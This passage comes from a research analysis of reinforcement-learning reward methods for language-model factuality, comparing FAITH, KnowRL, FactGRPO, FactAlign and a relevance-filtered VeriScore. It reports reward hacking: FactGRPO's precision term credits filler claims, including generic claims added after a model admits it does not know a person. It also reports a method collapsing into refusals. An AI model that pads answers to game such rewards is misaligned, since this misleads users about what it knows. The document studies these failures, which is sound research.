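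$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{answer matches reference}]+R_{\text{state}}(\text{question}),$$

where the second term is +2, +1, −1 or −2. This term is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't favour one answer over another. A refusal does not match the reference and therefore earns no more than a wrong guess. In the rerun on FAITH's own tests, the model almost never refused, although it classified between 17% and 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown.

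Fine-tuning on short reference answers cut the average biography from 274 words to three, and PPO left it at three. Amatya and colleagues conclude that FAITH rewards short answers, but its matching rule does not by itself favour them. An answer matches if it contains the reference or the reference contains it, so "Curie" would pass for "Marie Curie", but so would a long answer that contains the full name. The fine-tuning data are a more direct cause of the short answers, as the researchers acknowledge in their appendix.

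KnowRL's reward has three parts, but on free-form prompts only one of them distinguishes between answers. The format term checks for tags that the model never writes, and the factuality term needs a title to look up a Wikipedia page, which ordinary questions don't include. The remaining term is a language model's rating of the whole answer, which has only three possible values and so can't reflect how many details are wrong. KnowRL's biographies had the lowest precision of the five methods, 28.1%, but fine-tuning alone had already lowered precision to 27.0%.

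FactGRPO's reward measures long answers, but its precision term also credits filler claims, and its relevance term is usually too small to offset them. Amatya and colleagues trained one model without the relevance term and one with it, and in both runs the reward rose with the number of filler claims. In the run with the relevance term, the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only about a third of the time, so the term contributed 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

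For every method that gives long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler claims. For biographies, the share ranged from 36% (178 of 490 answers) for FactGRPO to 46% (223 of 490). The untrained model averaged about 1.4 filler claims per biography, compared with 1.1 for FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO had slightly more filler than the untrained model, 4.4 claims compared with 4.0. The researchers describe this as reward hacking, but the counts mainly show that the reward gives credit for filler, not that this short training run taught the model to write much more of it.

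The researchers also scored every model's answers with every method's reward. The FLAME-trained model's answers scored lower than the untrained model's on FLAME's own reward. They scored higher on the KnowRL and FAITH rewards, but no benchmark showed the same advantage.

### VeriScore with a relevance filter

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore without a relevance check, partly because SAFE's relevance check also removed verifiable claims. Amatya and colleagues added one. After VeriScore has extracted and verified the claims, a language model labels each one relevant or irrelevant to the prompt, and only supported, relevant claims receive credit.

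Irrelevant claims seem to stay in the denominator of the filtered precision score. On Alpaca-Fact, the filter removed about 20% of the untrained model's supported claims, and the model's precision fell by the same proportion, from 61.8% to 49.1%. An irrelevant claim would therefore lower the filtered score as much as a false claim does.

One prompt asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model from the first FactGRPO run replied that it might have no information about him, described what garden designers do, named a few famous ones and apologised. The table shows four of the claims extracted from this reply.

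| Claim | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Garden designers design and plan gardens | Supported | No credit |
| Garden designers consider the climate | Supported | No credit |
| Garden designers consider the soil type | Supported | No credit |
| Garden designers aim for a desired aesthetic | Supported | No credit |
| Precision on these claims | 4/4 | 0/4 |

The whole answer received 0.93 from FactGRPO's precision term. If the model had only admitted that it did not know Suarez, the answer would have contained no claims and received 0. The reward therefore encourages the model to add claims after honestly admitting that it does not know something.

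The filter changed the order of the methods, but not in the same way on both tests.

| Training | Biographies, precision before → after | Alpaca-Fact, precision before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% → 28.3% | 61.8% → 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% → 29.4% | 62.1% → 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% → 28.4% | 59.8% → 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% → 23.7% | 58.2% → 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% → 30.1% | 62.4% → 47.1% |
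| FAITH | 37.4% → 37.2% | 10.1% → 9.7% |

On biographies, FactGRPO moved from just below the untrained model to just above it. On Alpaca-Fact, it fell from first place to a tie for fourth. Most of these differences are not statistically significant. Apart from FAITH's very short answers, the only significant gain was in FactGRPO's filtered F1 on biographies, which was 34.2 compared with 32.5 for the untrained model. This gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised $K$, the target number of claims, from 20 to 23.

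The human check described earlier suggests that these filtered scores are too low, but the choice of evidence affected scores even more. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that produces long answers. With Wikipedia as the evidence, FactGRPO scored significantly higher than the untrained model.

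### What applies to token-level rewards

The study included no method that assigns credit to tokens or to spans shorter than a sentence. KnowRL sums its rewards into one score and gives every token in the response the same advantage, although Ren and colleagues describe the rewards as dense.

FactAlign comes closest. It uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single examples labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. An answer is good if its $F_1@100$ is above 0.75, and a sentence is good only if all its claims are supported. The total loss is

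$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}+2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sentences}}.$$

In the original experiments with one round of training, removing the sentence term lowered $F_1@100$ from 77.1 to 73.1 and precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. Amatya and colleagues did not repeat this comparison, so they did not test whether local labels help.

Their findings about the verifier do apply to dense rewards that rely on similar checks. A method that rewards the tokens of every supported claim, as FARCA does, can also reward filler. A method that checked biographies against Wikipedia alone would penalise many true details, because Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the biography claims that web search supported.

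Unstable claim extraction may do more harm at the token level. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Some of these differences cancel out in a score for the whole answer, but in a token-level method they can change which words are penalized.

The findings about particular reward formulas do not carry over to token-level methods in the same way. Filler raises FactGRPO's score for the whole answer, so it also makes the false tokens in that answer more likely. If each false token had its own penalty, the policy would still be penalised for "1921" however many true sentences surrounded it, although BALTO weakens this penalty somewhat by dividing by the number of labelled tokens. KnowRL collapsed into refusals because of the rewards it assigned to right answers, wrong answers and refusals, together with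 its training settings. A token-level method with a different reward would have a different threshold for answering, though one that only penalises errors would favour not answering even more strongly.
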